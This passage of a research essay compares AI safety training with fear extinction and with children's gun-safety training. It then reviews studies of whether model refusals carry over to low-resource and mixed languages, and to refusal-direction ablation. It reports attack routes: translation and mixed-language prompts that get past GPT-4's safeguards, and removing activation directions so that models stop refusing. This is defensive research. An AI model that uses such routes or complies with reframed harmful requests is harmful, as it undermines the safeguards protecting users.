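| The original fear context, after 2 or 30 days | No difference |
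| After three shocks without a tone | No difference |

The benefit of extinction in several contexts may have disappeared in new contexts after 30 days because the first test gave the single-context mice some extinction in new places. When another group had its first test in a familiar context, the benefit lasted. But extinction in several contexts did not help mice that went back to where they had learned the fear.

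Werne, Chadwick and Seriès (2026), in *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, describe a simulation that suggests why extinction in several contexts might help. Their neural network represented each context as a pattern of 50 features. They compared extinction in one context with the same total amount spread over four, each sharing about 80% of its features with the context where the network had acquired the fear. Extinction in four contexts left less fear in a new one. Each move to another context brought back some of the fear, and the resulting prediction error strengthened the safety learning attached to the features the contexts shared.

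How well extinction carried over depended heavily on how similar the contexts were. Extinction contexts nearly identical to the original one added little variety. When the new context shared only 60% of its features with the original, extinction did not carry over to it at all, however varied the extinction contexts had been. These numbers depend on the simulation's settings. Werne and colleagues also gave the safety cells a higher activation threshold than the fear cells. The simulation therefore assumes that safety learning is more specific to its context than fear learning, and cannot be evidence for that claim.

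Human trials of extinction in multiple contexts have given both positive and null results. Krisch, Bandarian-Balooch and Neumann (2018), in *Effects of extended extinction and multiple extinction contexts on ABA renewal*, tested 121 students. After 12 extinction trials in one context, students again expected a shock in the original context. Spreading the 12 trials over several contexts weakened this effect, as did giving 36 trials, and doing both weakened it most. Since more training also helps, a fair test of variety has to hold the amount of training constant.

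Hermann and colleagues gave 49 men 16 extinction trials each, with pictures of either one room or four. A week later, the two groups' skin responses did not differ in a new room, but neither group reacted reliably more there than in the extinction room, so there was little renewed fear to reduce. Brain scans did show a difference between the groups. In the new room, compared with the extinction room, the four-room group had a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

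Across studies, extinguishing a response in several contexts reduces its return, and the average effect is large. Bustamante, Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Extinction in multiple contexts reduces the return of extinguished responses*, pooled 25 studies, 18 of them on people, and found an effect of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.16) on a scale nearly identical to d. The results varied widely, and one of two tests suggested that some null results had gone unpublished. Chao (2024), in *Learning in Multiple Contexts*, found a similar effect of 0.82 in 16 experiments on 573 people, also with signs of unpublished null results.

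Chao also assumed a p-value of 0.06 for four null results in his human and rat analyses that were reported without one. That is just above the usual threshold for significance, so it treats those results as about as strong as null results can be. The benefit is probably real, but it may well be smaller than these averages.

The two meta-analyses also disagree about the return to the original context. Chao found a clear benefit for rats in new contexts but no reliable benefit back in the original one, much as in the 2026 mouse experiments. Bustamante and colleagues, who reviewed mostly human studies, found a somewhat larger benefit in the original context than in new ones.

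### How far the parallel with safety training goes

In this comparison, pretraining corresponds to conditioning and safety training to extinction, with typed English chat as context B. A spoken request resembles context C, where the model has had little practice at refusing. Claude v1.3 fit this pattern when it answered the stop-sign question only in another encoding. Some of Claude's unsafe behaviour in autonomous work may fit it too, since one proposed explanation is a return to pretraining tendencies. But safety training can also improve refusals in languages it did not include, so the suppression sometimes carries over to new contexts.

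The comparison between animals and models has limits even where their behaviour looks similar, because some of the evidence on how extinction works comes from brain regions that models do not have. When Hammerman and colleagues silenced the upper part of the hippocampus, which helps to represent places, mice no longer benefited from extinction training in several contexts. We can infer little from this about a network without a hippocampus.

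Safety training also differs from extinction in that it adds a response as well as suppressing one. A mouse in extinction only has to stop freezing, whereas safety training makes a model more likely to refuse. The refusal direction is some evidence that models represent refusal actively. If a model answers a harmful request in a new channel, the old tendency to comply may have escaped suppression, or the input may never have triggered refusal. The answer alone does not show which happened. The fear research also does not establish that safety training leaves the older tendency intact, so researchers have to test this in the models themselves.

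Most fear experiments establish the fear in a single context, whereas pretraining covers a wide variety of material. Chao and McConnell note that responses learned in several contexts return more strongly after extinction, and that extinction in several contexts then helps less. Rats and people have both shown this. Safety training in three or four channels may therefore achieve less than most fear experiments suggest against a tendency that pretraining established in far more settings.

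### The several-contexts prediction

Suppression trained in several contexts should hold better in an untrained context than suppression trained in only one. To test this in language models, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same number of safety examples, one entirely in typed English and the other in a mixture of typed English, typed Spanish and speech. Both would then receive matched requests as images, which neither had met in safety training. If this prediction is right, the copy with varied training should have the lower carryover failure rate on the images, without refusing more harmless requests. Better refusals in Spanish or speech would not count as support, since that copy practised them directly. The advantage should also shrink as the untrained channel becomes less like the trained ones, and it may disappear when the model goes from answering a user to acting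 through tools.

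## Children who know the gun safety rule but do not follow it

The fear experiments mostly recorded what animals and people did. Researchers who teach gun safety can also ask children what they should do, and the children's answers are often much better than their behaviour. Language models show a similar gap when they refuse a request in words but carry it out through tools.

American programmes teach children four steps to take if they find a gun: stop, don't touch it, leave the area and tell an adult. The National Rifle Association, which represents gun owners, runs a programme named after its cartoon mascot, Eddie Eagle. It says that the programme has reached more than 32 million children, according to van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Stop, don't touch, run away!*

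### Saying the rule, acting it out and finding a gun

Kelso, Miltenberger and colleagues (2007), in *Teaching skills to second and third grade children to prevent gun play*, tested children in three ways. First, a researcher described a situation, such as finding a gun under the steps at a friend's house, and asked what the child would do. Next, the child acted out the response, with another object standing in for the gun. In the last test, called an in situ test, an adult sent the child on an errand to another room, where the researchers had left a disabled gun, and the researchers watched in secret.

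Children scored from 0 to 3 on each test. A child who touched the gun got 0, whatever happened afterwards. A child who didn't touch it got 1, or 2 if they also left the area at once, or 3 if they did both and told an adult.

When an adult asks a child about guns, the question is a strong cue for the safe answer, and that cue is missing when the child finds a gun in an empty room. In *Teaching Safety Skills to Children*, Baruni and Miltenberger (2022) therefore stress in situ tests.

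### Rehearsal and training on the spot

In *An evaluation of two procedures for training skills to prevent gun play*, Himle, Miltenberger and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 31 children aged four and five to the Eddie Eagle programme, behavioural skills training or no training. In behavioural skills training, an adult explains and demonstrates the rule, then the child rehearses it and the adult corrects mistakes. Both programmes taught children to say the rule. Only the children who had rehearsed it could act it out, and neither trained group followed it when they found a gun.

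The Eddie Eagle children failed because they had apparently never learned the actions. The other children had learned them but did not use them outside the lesson, which is closer to a carryover failure.

In situ training is meant to close that gap. If a child finds the gun and doesn't follow the rule, a trainer walks in, turns the test into a lesson and has the child practise there. Kelso and colleagues describe two further studies in which all the four- and five-year-olds learned to act safely through rehearsal and in situ training together. In a 2004 study of six- and seven-year-olds by Gatheridge and others, rehearsal alone was enough, but the Eddie Eagle programme was not. After one in situ session, 11 of the 13 Eddie Eagle children who had failed with the found gun followed the rule.

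The study by Kelso and colleagues itself gave a less tidy result. They taught children aged eight and nine in a single session of 45 minutes to an hour, and 28 children completed the study. The average scores were:

| Training | Saying the rule | Acting it out | Finding a gun | Touched the found gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Eagle | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Behavioural skills training | 2.78 | 3.00 | 2.22 | 0 of 9 |
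| None | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2 of 8 |

The three groups did not differ reliably in how they responded to finding a gun. All nine children in the rehearsal group acted out the rule perfectly straight after training, but only five followed it fully when they found a gun within a week. Four of the ten Eddie Eagle children followed it fully. The version of Eddie Eagle for this age group included some role play, which may be why the two programmes differed less than in the study of younger children.

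The ten trained children who did not follow the whole rule then had in situ training. Five followed it after one session, three after two and one after three. The last child had still not followed it after two sessions and was unavailable for another test.

In situ training may work for reasons besides practice. A child whom a trainer has surprised beside a gun may suspect that the next gun is also a test. Incentives can matter too. In Hanratty's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Teaching Package Utilizing Behavioral Skills Training*, five of seven preschoolers showed the skills after in situ training and additional reinforcement or time out. The other two did not complete the study.

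A child may know the rule and remember it, but still prefer to play with the gun. This differs from both failures in the fortress experiments, where people either had no useful story or had one but did not think of it. A reminder might do little for such a child.

### What the small studies can show

Schwebel, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Study protocol*, note that the largest of the studies by Miltenberger and colleagues had 45 participants, and that many had fewer than ten. Success rates from groups this small are imprecise. If 11 of 13 children succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 98%. Small comparisons can also miss large effects, so finding no reliable difference between Eddie Eagle and rehearsal among the eight- and nine-year-olds does not show that the programmes worked equally well.

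Some of the smallest studies use single-case designs, which compare each child's behaviour before and after training. In a multiple-baseline design, researchers test several children repeatedly and start training each one at a different time. If each child begins to act safely only after their own training starts, the change is unlikely to be a coincidence. A few children can therefore be enough to show that training changed their behaviour, but not to estimate how many other children would respond or which of two programmes works better on average.

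The training procedure also raises the reported success rates. Trainers repeat in situ sessions until a child succeeds, so a high final rate shows that most children can learn the behaviour eventually, but it is little evidence of what one lesson achieves. Kelso and colleagues compared the retrained children with untrained children who had taken the found-gun test only once, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating the test.

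Reported sample sizes can also leave out children who drop out. Hanratty began with seven preschoolers, but *Firearm injury and young children* (Miller, Itani and colleagues, 2025) lists the later journal article with a sample of five.

*Evaluating Small-scale Simulation for Training Firearm Safety Skills* (Maxfield, Miltenberger and Novotny, 2019) describes three children aged three to five who practised in a small-scale simulation and were then tested in the natural setting. All three learned the skills from the simulation, two of them after the first round of training. This suggests that children need not practise in the real setting, although a sample of three is too small to show how often simulation would be enough.

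### Programmes that improve knowledge but not behaviour

Schwebel and colleagues discuss two systematic reviews, covering 12 and 10 studies of children, which suggest that most existing programmes are ineffective. Many trials found no effect, or found that children learned the basic facts but behaved no more safely. Rutgers' *Findings suggest that children do not retain safety skills* reports that programmes with modelling, simulation or feedback did slightly better than those that handed out literature, but most of them still failed to get children to act on what they had learned.

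In *Teaching firearm safety to children*, Hardy (2002) gave 34 children aged four to seven a week-long programme that taught skills as well as facts, and compared them with 36 untrained children. When pairs of children later had access to a semi-automatic pistol, 53% of the pairs played with it, and the training made no detectable difference. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that a programme described as "skills-based" can leave a lot of dangerous behaviour in place.

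The newest programmes have better evidence, but it does not yet show what children do when they find a gun. Schwebel, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ShootSafe, an Interactive, Sequential Website to Teach Youths Firearms Safety*, randomly assigned 163 children aged 10 to 12 to a gun safety website or a control website. The gun safety group knew more, reported safer intentions and behaved more safely in simulated hunting, both right after training and four months later. The outcomes that Schwebel (2026) lists in *ShootSafe* are questionnaires, photographs, storyboards and simulations. These are closer to tests of whether children can say the rule or act it out than to tests of what they do when they find a gun and appear to be alone.

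### A one-minute video that changed behaviour

The best evidence that instruction alone can change behaviour is a randomised trial by Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman (2023), which they summarise in The Conversation. They tested 226 children aged 8 to 12, in pairs who already knew each other. At home, each child watched a one-minute video on either gun safety or car safety. The same university police chief, in full uniform, presented both videos.

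A week later, the pairs came to a laboratory and watched scenes from a violent film. They then had 20 minutes in a playroom with toys and a file cabinet that contained two disabled handguns. A hidden camera recorded them. In all, 216 children found the guns:

| What the children did | Gun safety video | Car safety video |
|---|---|---|
| Told an adult | 33.9% | 10.6% |
| Touched a gun | 39.3% | 67.3% |
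| Pulled the trigger | 8.9% | 29.8% |
| Average time holding a gun, among those who touched one | 42.0 seconds | 99.9 seconds |

These are large differences for a one-minute lesson without any practice, yet a small study could easily miss them. With ten children in each group, a standard test would detect a difference as large as the one in touching only about one time in ten. Children tested in pairs influence each other, so 216 of them provide less information than 216 tested alone, but still far more than the earlier studies had.

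Most children who saw the gun safety video did not follow the whole rule. Only about a third told an adult, so at least two-thirds would have scored below 3 on Kelso and colleagues' scale. By that strict standard, the video group did no better than the trained eight- and nine-year-olds, though the two situations were not identical. Part of the apparent conflict between the trial and the earlier research therefore comes from different definitions of success.

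In *Study finds how to reduce risk of kids playing* (Grabmeier, 2023), Bushman suggests that the video worked because it featured an authority figure in uniform, whereas Eddie Eagle is a cartoon bird. The trial could not test this explanation, because the police chief appeared in both videos. It shows that the message about guns mattered, but not whether it would have worked less well coming from a cartoon. A weak counterexample is a two-hour presentation on gun violence by a doctor and a police officer, mentioned in the National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005). An evaluation found that it improved students' knowledge but not their attitudes or behaviour. Little is known about that evaluation, and the presentation covered the consequences of violence, not what to do about a found gun.

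The video also gave concrete instructions, but these can't explain why it succeeded and Eddie Eagle usually failed, because Eddie Eagle's message is just as concrete. *Does a Gun Safety Video Make Kids Safer Around Actual Guns?* (Stocker, 2023) reproduces the video's script, in which the chief tells children not to pick up or move a real gun and to tell an adult where it is.

Age and sample size seem more likely explanations. Most of the discouraging experiments involved children under eight, and the study of eight- and nine-year-olds was too small to detect even a large benefit.

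The video may also have acted as a reminder, since many children that age already know some of the rule. The untrained children in the study by Kelso and colleagues averaged 1.67 out of 3 when asked what they would do. In the video trial, children who had earlier been taught gun safety behaved more safely, although they may have differed from the others in other ways. If the video mainly reminded children of a rule they knew, it worked somewhat like the hint in the fortress experiments. The video could also have made children suspect that the gun in the playroom was part of the study.

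Kjærvik and Bushman tested the children only once, a week after the video, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues quote the American Academy of Pediatrics, which advises parents that teaching children about gun safety "is not enough" and recommends keeping guns locked and unloaded if they are in the home at all.

### The practise-the-action prediction

Learning to state a rule should change behaviour only partly unless the learner also practises the action. It should have some effect, because the video trial found that some instruction evidently does carry over. Similarly, safety training on written answers alone should make a language model's actions somewhat safer, but less so than training that includes actions.

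The parallel is imperfect because a child who says "I would tell an adult" is only describing a safe action, whereas a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat is taking one, since the harm would have been in the answer. Chat training therefore resembles rehearsal in one setting more than memorising a rule, which gives some reason to expect more carryover than the classroom programmes achieved. Anthropic's chat-based training did make Claude act more safely in autonomous work.

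A developer could test this with two copies of a model, much as for the several-contexts prediction. The first copy's safety examples would all be chats, while half of the second's would be agentic tasks in which it learns to withhold a harmful tool call. The developer would then test both on agentic tasks with unfamiliar tools. The second copy should have the lower carryover failure rate, without refusing more harmless tasks. The first should still act more safely than a model with no safety training, just as children who saw the gun safety video did better than those who saw one about cars. If the two copies acted equally safely, the prediction that practising the action helps would be wrong.

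## Refusal in languages with little training data

Translating a typed request changes little apart from the language, since the user still asks a question in a chat and the model still answers in text. Translation is therefore a simpler test than speech or tool use of whether safety training carries over.

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and others translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and could get OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer 79% of them, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. In high-resource languages the figure stayed below 15%. Yue Deng and others then found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Lingfeng Shen and others found that models also followed instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, so some of the harmful answers may not have been useful.

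### The same requests in 60 languages

Newer models differ widely in how reliably they refuse harmful requests that have been translated from English. The broadest comparison uses MSafeTemp, the dataset used for the Olmo and Qwen results mentioned earlier. Neuwinger and colleagues built it from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard English test set.

They first turned each request into a template. A language model picked out the few words that made the request harmful and replaced them with labelled slots. In an invented example, "Write an advert for heroin" would become "Write an advert for [illicit substance]". The template is harmless by itself, so the model will translate it. It then fills the slots directly in the target language, in three ways:

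- Translated variants use general harmful terms, such as the names of other drugs.
- Localised variants use groups, institutions or events that matter to speakers of the language.
- Harmless variants use innocent terms, so the example might become an advert for herbal tea.

A second model checked the results. Each template and its two paraphrases had up to five fillings each, so one request could produce 15 translated variants per language. The test contains more than 216,000 prompts in 60 languages, but they all come from the same 200 requests, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts would.

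The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests unsafely, and how often it refused the harmless variants. "Rebuilt English" means English requests that went through the same template process as the translations.

| Model | Original English | Rebuilt English | Translated | Harmless variants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
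| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

A model's safety in English is a poor predictor of its safety in other languages. Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the original English requests, matching the safest models, but was the least safe in translation, with 13.7% of its answers unsafe. That figure is therefore close to the rate at which its safe behaviour in English failed to carry over. Qwen3.5-27B nearly closed the gap between English and translation without refusing many harmless requests on this test. On a second set of 500 requests, most of which use manipulative framing, it was just as safe but refused 17% of the harmless variants.

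Model size does not explain the differences. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, was no safer on translated prompts than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Llama had a higher unsafe rate in English than in translation. Part of that gap comes from wording, since rebuilding the English requests from templates lowered the English rate from 13% to 8%. The remaining gap was under three points, and about one point on the second set of requests.

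These percentages also depend on the judge. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge 5,000 answers, and both agreed only moderately with the main judge about which answers were unsafe. The main judge was stricter and marked partial answers as unsafe that the others accepted. In this sample, the main judge had found three gaps between English and translation. One of the other judges confirmed all three, and the other confirmed two. The direction of the large gaps is therefore more certain than their exact size.

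Evidence about closed commercial models is weaker. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests per language. Gemini refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. But the English requests were blunt, while their counterparts in the other languages were often framed as folklore, fiction or historical research, which could account for much of the difference. Faruna also identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so the test could count a refusal written in Yoruba as an answer. With 14 requests, one changed response moves a rate by seven points. The results suggest that Gemini refused less often in the other languages than in English, but they can't establish how much less.

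### Why the rarest languages are not always the worst

If a shortage of training data were the whole explanation, models would do worst in the rarest languages. Olmo did worst in Albanian, Bengali and Greek. In Amharic, which has far less text online than Greek, its unsafe rate was only 7.8%. The harmless variants help to explain this:

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B: unsafe answers | Llama-3.3-70B: harmless refused | Olmo-3.1-32B: unsafe answers | Olmo-3.1-32B: harmless refused |
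|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| French | 1.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Greek | 10.2% | 2.9% | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 1.2% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Amharic | 9.6% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.8% |

In languages where either model gave many unsafe answers, it usually also refused few harmless requests. This suggests that the models' general readiness to refuse changes with the language. Llama refused far more readily in Dutch than in English, which made it safer but much less helpful. Its poor safety result in English may therefore have little to do with how well it recognises harm in English.

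Olmo's results in Amharic don't fit this pattern. It refused almost no harmless requests, yet it gave fewer unsafe answers than in Greek or Bengali. Many of its Amharic answers may have been safe by accident, as the mismatched generalisation hypothesis predicts for languages a model handles poorly.

Users can also combine languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study by Jiayang Song and others in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40% of the time and GPT-3.5's up to 67%. Many people, including many Africans, mix languages in ordinary conversation, so testing one language at a time leaves out a common way of writing. MSafeTemp also consists of single typed messages, so it does not test how models respond to the same languages in speech or in web pages they retrieve.

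### Harms that belong to one culture

Translated requests usually keep their English names and settings, so they can't show whether a model would recognise an extremist group from Latvia or Nigeria as readily as an American one. To find local names, Neuwinger and colleagues generated a "cultural card" listing groups, institutions, historical events and sensitive subjects for nearly every language. Only about a quarter of the templates had a slot where a local name made sense.

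Five of the seven models in a paired comparison gave fewer unsafe answers to localised requests than to translated ones. The localised requests often differed in wording as well as names, so Neuwinger and colleagues also tested two models in 12 languages with the wording kept fixed. Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 13.1% of the requests with local names and 11.2% of those with general terms. For Olmo, the figures were 13.3% and 14.0%.

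Translated requests and versions with local names exposed different failures. The successful requests of each kind overlapped by less than half, and about 45% of the failures that appeared with only one kind appeared only with local names. A developer who tested only translations would get roughly the right failure rate but miss many specific failures. The local names may also have made some requests more serious than their English originals, but each request kept the original's harm label.

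Refusal tests can miss local harms. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Isa Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The same model gave unsafe answers to only 0.5% of the translated Hausa requests in MSafeTemp. Asking whether a product is safe is not a harmful request, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still give a dangerous answer if it lacks accurate information about the product.

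### Does one refusal direction serve every language?

Researchers have also compared models' internal activations across languages, because behaviour alone does not show where a refusal fails. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Xinpeng Wang and others studied 14 languages. They computed refusal directions from prompts in several of them and changed models' activations along those directions. Removing a direction makes a model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse more. When they removed the English direction, refusals fell sharply in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. They concluded that the refusal directions are roughly parallel across these languages.

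Only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, clearly had little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests before any intervention. The separation score measures how cleanly the model's activations for harmful prompts separate from those for harmless ones. It is near 1 when the two groups are distinct and near 0 when they largely overlap.

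| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

These rates are much higher than those in MSafeTemp, partly because Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal, including harmless or useless ones, while Neuwinger and colleagues counted only unsafe answers. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the time, but only 16% of its answers counted as successful attacks.

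The English direction worked very well in Belarusian. Removing it raised the share of requests the model did not refuse from 24% to 99%, and adding it lowered the share to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding it still left more than 40% of harmful requests without a refusal.

The effect of removing a direction is harder to measure in Bashkir and Tajik, since the model refused so little to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

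$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. A score of 1 means that removing the direction eliminated every remaining refusal, and 0 means that it changed nothing. The English direction scored high in all four languages, and the Belarusian direction scored high in all but Bashkir, where it scored 0.13. When Ivanova removed the supposed refusal direction for Bashkir, the model refused more requests in Bashkir, and $c$ fell from 0.88 to 0.72, a score of −1.3. The exact score means little, because the model had refused only 12% of the requests before the removal, so small changes in $c$ produce large changes in the score. But removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction also had little effect on the model's refusals in English.

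One would expect this if the model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir and Tajik. If the two groups of activations overlap, the difference between their averages is mostly noise. Wang's claim therefore seems to hold among languages in which a model already refuses fairly reliably. The evidence from Bashkir and Tajik suggests that English safety training often doesn't carry over to languages like these.

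### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Tajik may not have detected the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The fortress experiments used a hint to distinguish between two similar failures.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue that models understand harmful requests in African languages but do not connect that understanding to refusal. The researchers translated an existing set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote localised versions of the questions. The models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

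For each language, Oppong and colleagues took the average activation for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for safe prompts in the same language. This removes the general effect of writing in Twi or Swahili. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction remained:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

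Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English refusal direction, and $r_{\ell}$ is the corresponding difference in another language. Suppose the English direction is (4, 0), as in the earlier two-number example, and the Swahili difference is (1.1, 3). The retained share is then 4.4/16, or 27.5%. A negative share means that harmful prompts move the activations away from the English refusal direction.

The shares for the literal translations, measured at the sixteenth layer, were:

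| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 combinations kept less than 10% of the English signal, and half were negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili. Native speakers who read the models' answers also judged that Llama refused comparatively well in that language, which suggests that the measure captures something relevant to behaviour.

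It is less clear that the models understood the requests. Oppong and colleagues point out that the vectors for literal and localised prompts were very similar (0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). But both versions are in the same language, so their similarity does not show that a model connected either one with the meaning of the English original. Both vectors are also differences from the same average of safe prompts, which tends to make them more alike regardless of what the model understood.

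The native speakers' notes suggest that the models often understood the prompts poorly. The models repeated themselves, copied the prompt, switched to other languages or produced corrupted Amharic script. The best evidence for Oppong and colleagues' explanation is a fluent, grammatical Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request it had evidently understood. Oppong and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts from English activations and applied it to other languages. The classifier often labelled Mistral's Swahili activations unsafe, even though they pointed slightly away from the English refusal direction. Mistral may therefore detect some of the harm in Swahili prompts without refusing.

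In Bashkir and Tajik, recognising harm seems to be the weaker step, because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap heavily. Adding the English refusal direction restored many refusals in these languages, but it pushes the model towards refusing regardless of the prompt's content, so the restored refusals don't show that the model had recognised the harm.

The reminder prediction is a more direct test, but a researcher should first ask the model, in Tajik and in a separate conversation, whether each request is harmful. If the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a reminder can only make it refuse more requests of both kinds.

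Similarly, training that strengthens the link between recognising harm and refusing should make a model safer with little downside, provided the model recognises the harm. In a language where it doesn't, training can make the model safer only by teaching it to recognise harm or by making it refuse more harmless requests.

### What training in many languages achieved

Neuwinger and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They took 2,000 harmful requests from another English dataset and used the template method to produce training examples in 44 languages. They first trained the models on written examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These examples made up about a quarter of the training mix, and the rest was general instructions.

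Preference training followed, using pairs of the model's own answers. For Apertus-8B, over 90% of the pairs involved harmless requests, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. The model seldom complied with harmful requests after the first stage, so there were few unsafe answers to use in pairs.

The table shows results on the HarmBench requests, which the models had not seen in training. The first two result columns are averages across languages, and the last is the score on GSM8K, an English test of school mathematics.

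| Model and stage | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| After written examples | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| After preference training | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| After written examples | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| After preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
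| After written examples | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| After preference training | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |

Unsafe answers fell steeply in all three models, but the effect on over-refusal varied. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests than before, and Llama refused about as many. Olmo went from refusing 2.7% of harmless requests to almost 20%, although its over-refusal in English stayed at about 10%. The training seems to have made Olmo more willing to refuse in other languages without teaching it to tell harmful from harmless requests as well as it does in English.

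Some of this over-refusal may be less serious than it looks. Native speakers disputed many of the "harmless" labels. When another judge counted only full refusals in a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama, most of the increase after the first stage disappeared, because many of the supposed refusals were partial or hedged answers.

The losses of 7 to 16 points in mathematics are harder to dismiss. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data was partly responsible, and another of their experiments supports this. They trained five base models, which had only been pretrained, on the safety examples alone. Mathematics scores rose or stayed within a point in four of them, and fell by about five points in Apertus-8B. Safety training in many languages therefore need not lower mathematics scores this much.

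The most important result for carryover concerns 16 languages that the training data left out:

| Model | Trained languages, before and after | Untrained languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Unsafe answers became almost as rare in the untrained languages as in the trained ones. Some of the untrained languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Apertus also improved greatly in Basque and Georgian, which have no close relatives in that data. It improved least in Zulu, where unsafe answers fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, where they fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. This fits Shen's finding, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, that safety training mainly helps in languages that pretraining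 covered well.

In one language, Amharic, Olmo's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although the training included Amharic. The training may have improved Olmo's Amharic, which would make its harmful answers more usable. If so, the earlier rate was low partly because Olmo wrote Amharic less well.

These results are consistent with the prediction that safety training in several contexts should carry over to new ones, but they do not test it properly. Neuwinger and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same number of examples in English alone, so the gains could come from the amount of training rather than its variety. Every request was also typed text in a chat, so in a broader sense the languages share a channel.

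A related result has the same weakness. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the Llama model that Krasnodębska and colleagues had trained to refuse in 12 European languages. On another test, it gave almost no unsafe answers in nine languages, eight of them from outside Europe, while 3.3% of the original Llama's answers were unsafe. But the model may simply have learned to refuse more often. The better reply in its training pairs was always a refusal, and this comparison used only harmful requests, so it could not show whether the model also refused harmless ones.

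The quality of training examples matters as well as their number. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, a model trained on a stronger model's refusals became up to 16.6 points easier to manipulate because some of those refusals were ambiguous, and removing the ambiguous ones reduced the problem. Teaching an existing model a new language can also weaken its refusals, even when all the new text is harmless. Developers who adapt an English-trained model to a local language therefore need to retest its safety.

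### Training the pathways that languages share

If refusals in different languages depend on some of the same internal parts, developers might be able to train only those parts. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shared parts in three models. They first identified units that contributed strongly to refusals but were not among the most important for ordinary answers. They then linked units in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together or if changing one altered the other. They called these links safety pathways and compared the English pathways with those for nine other languages.

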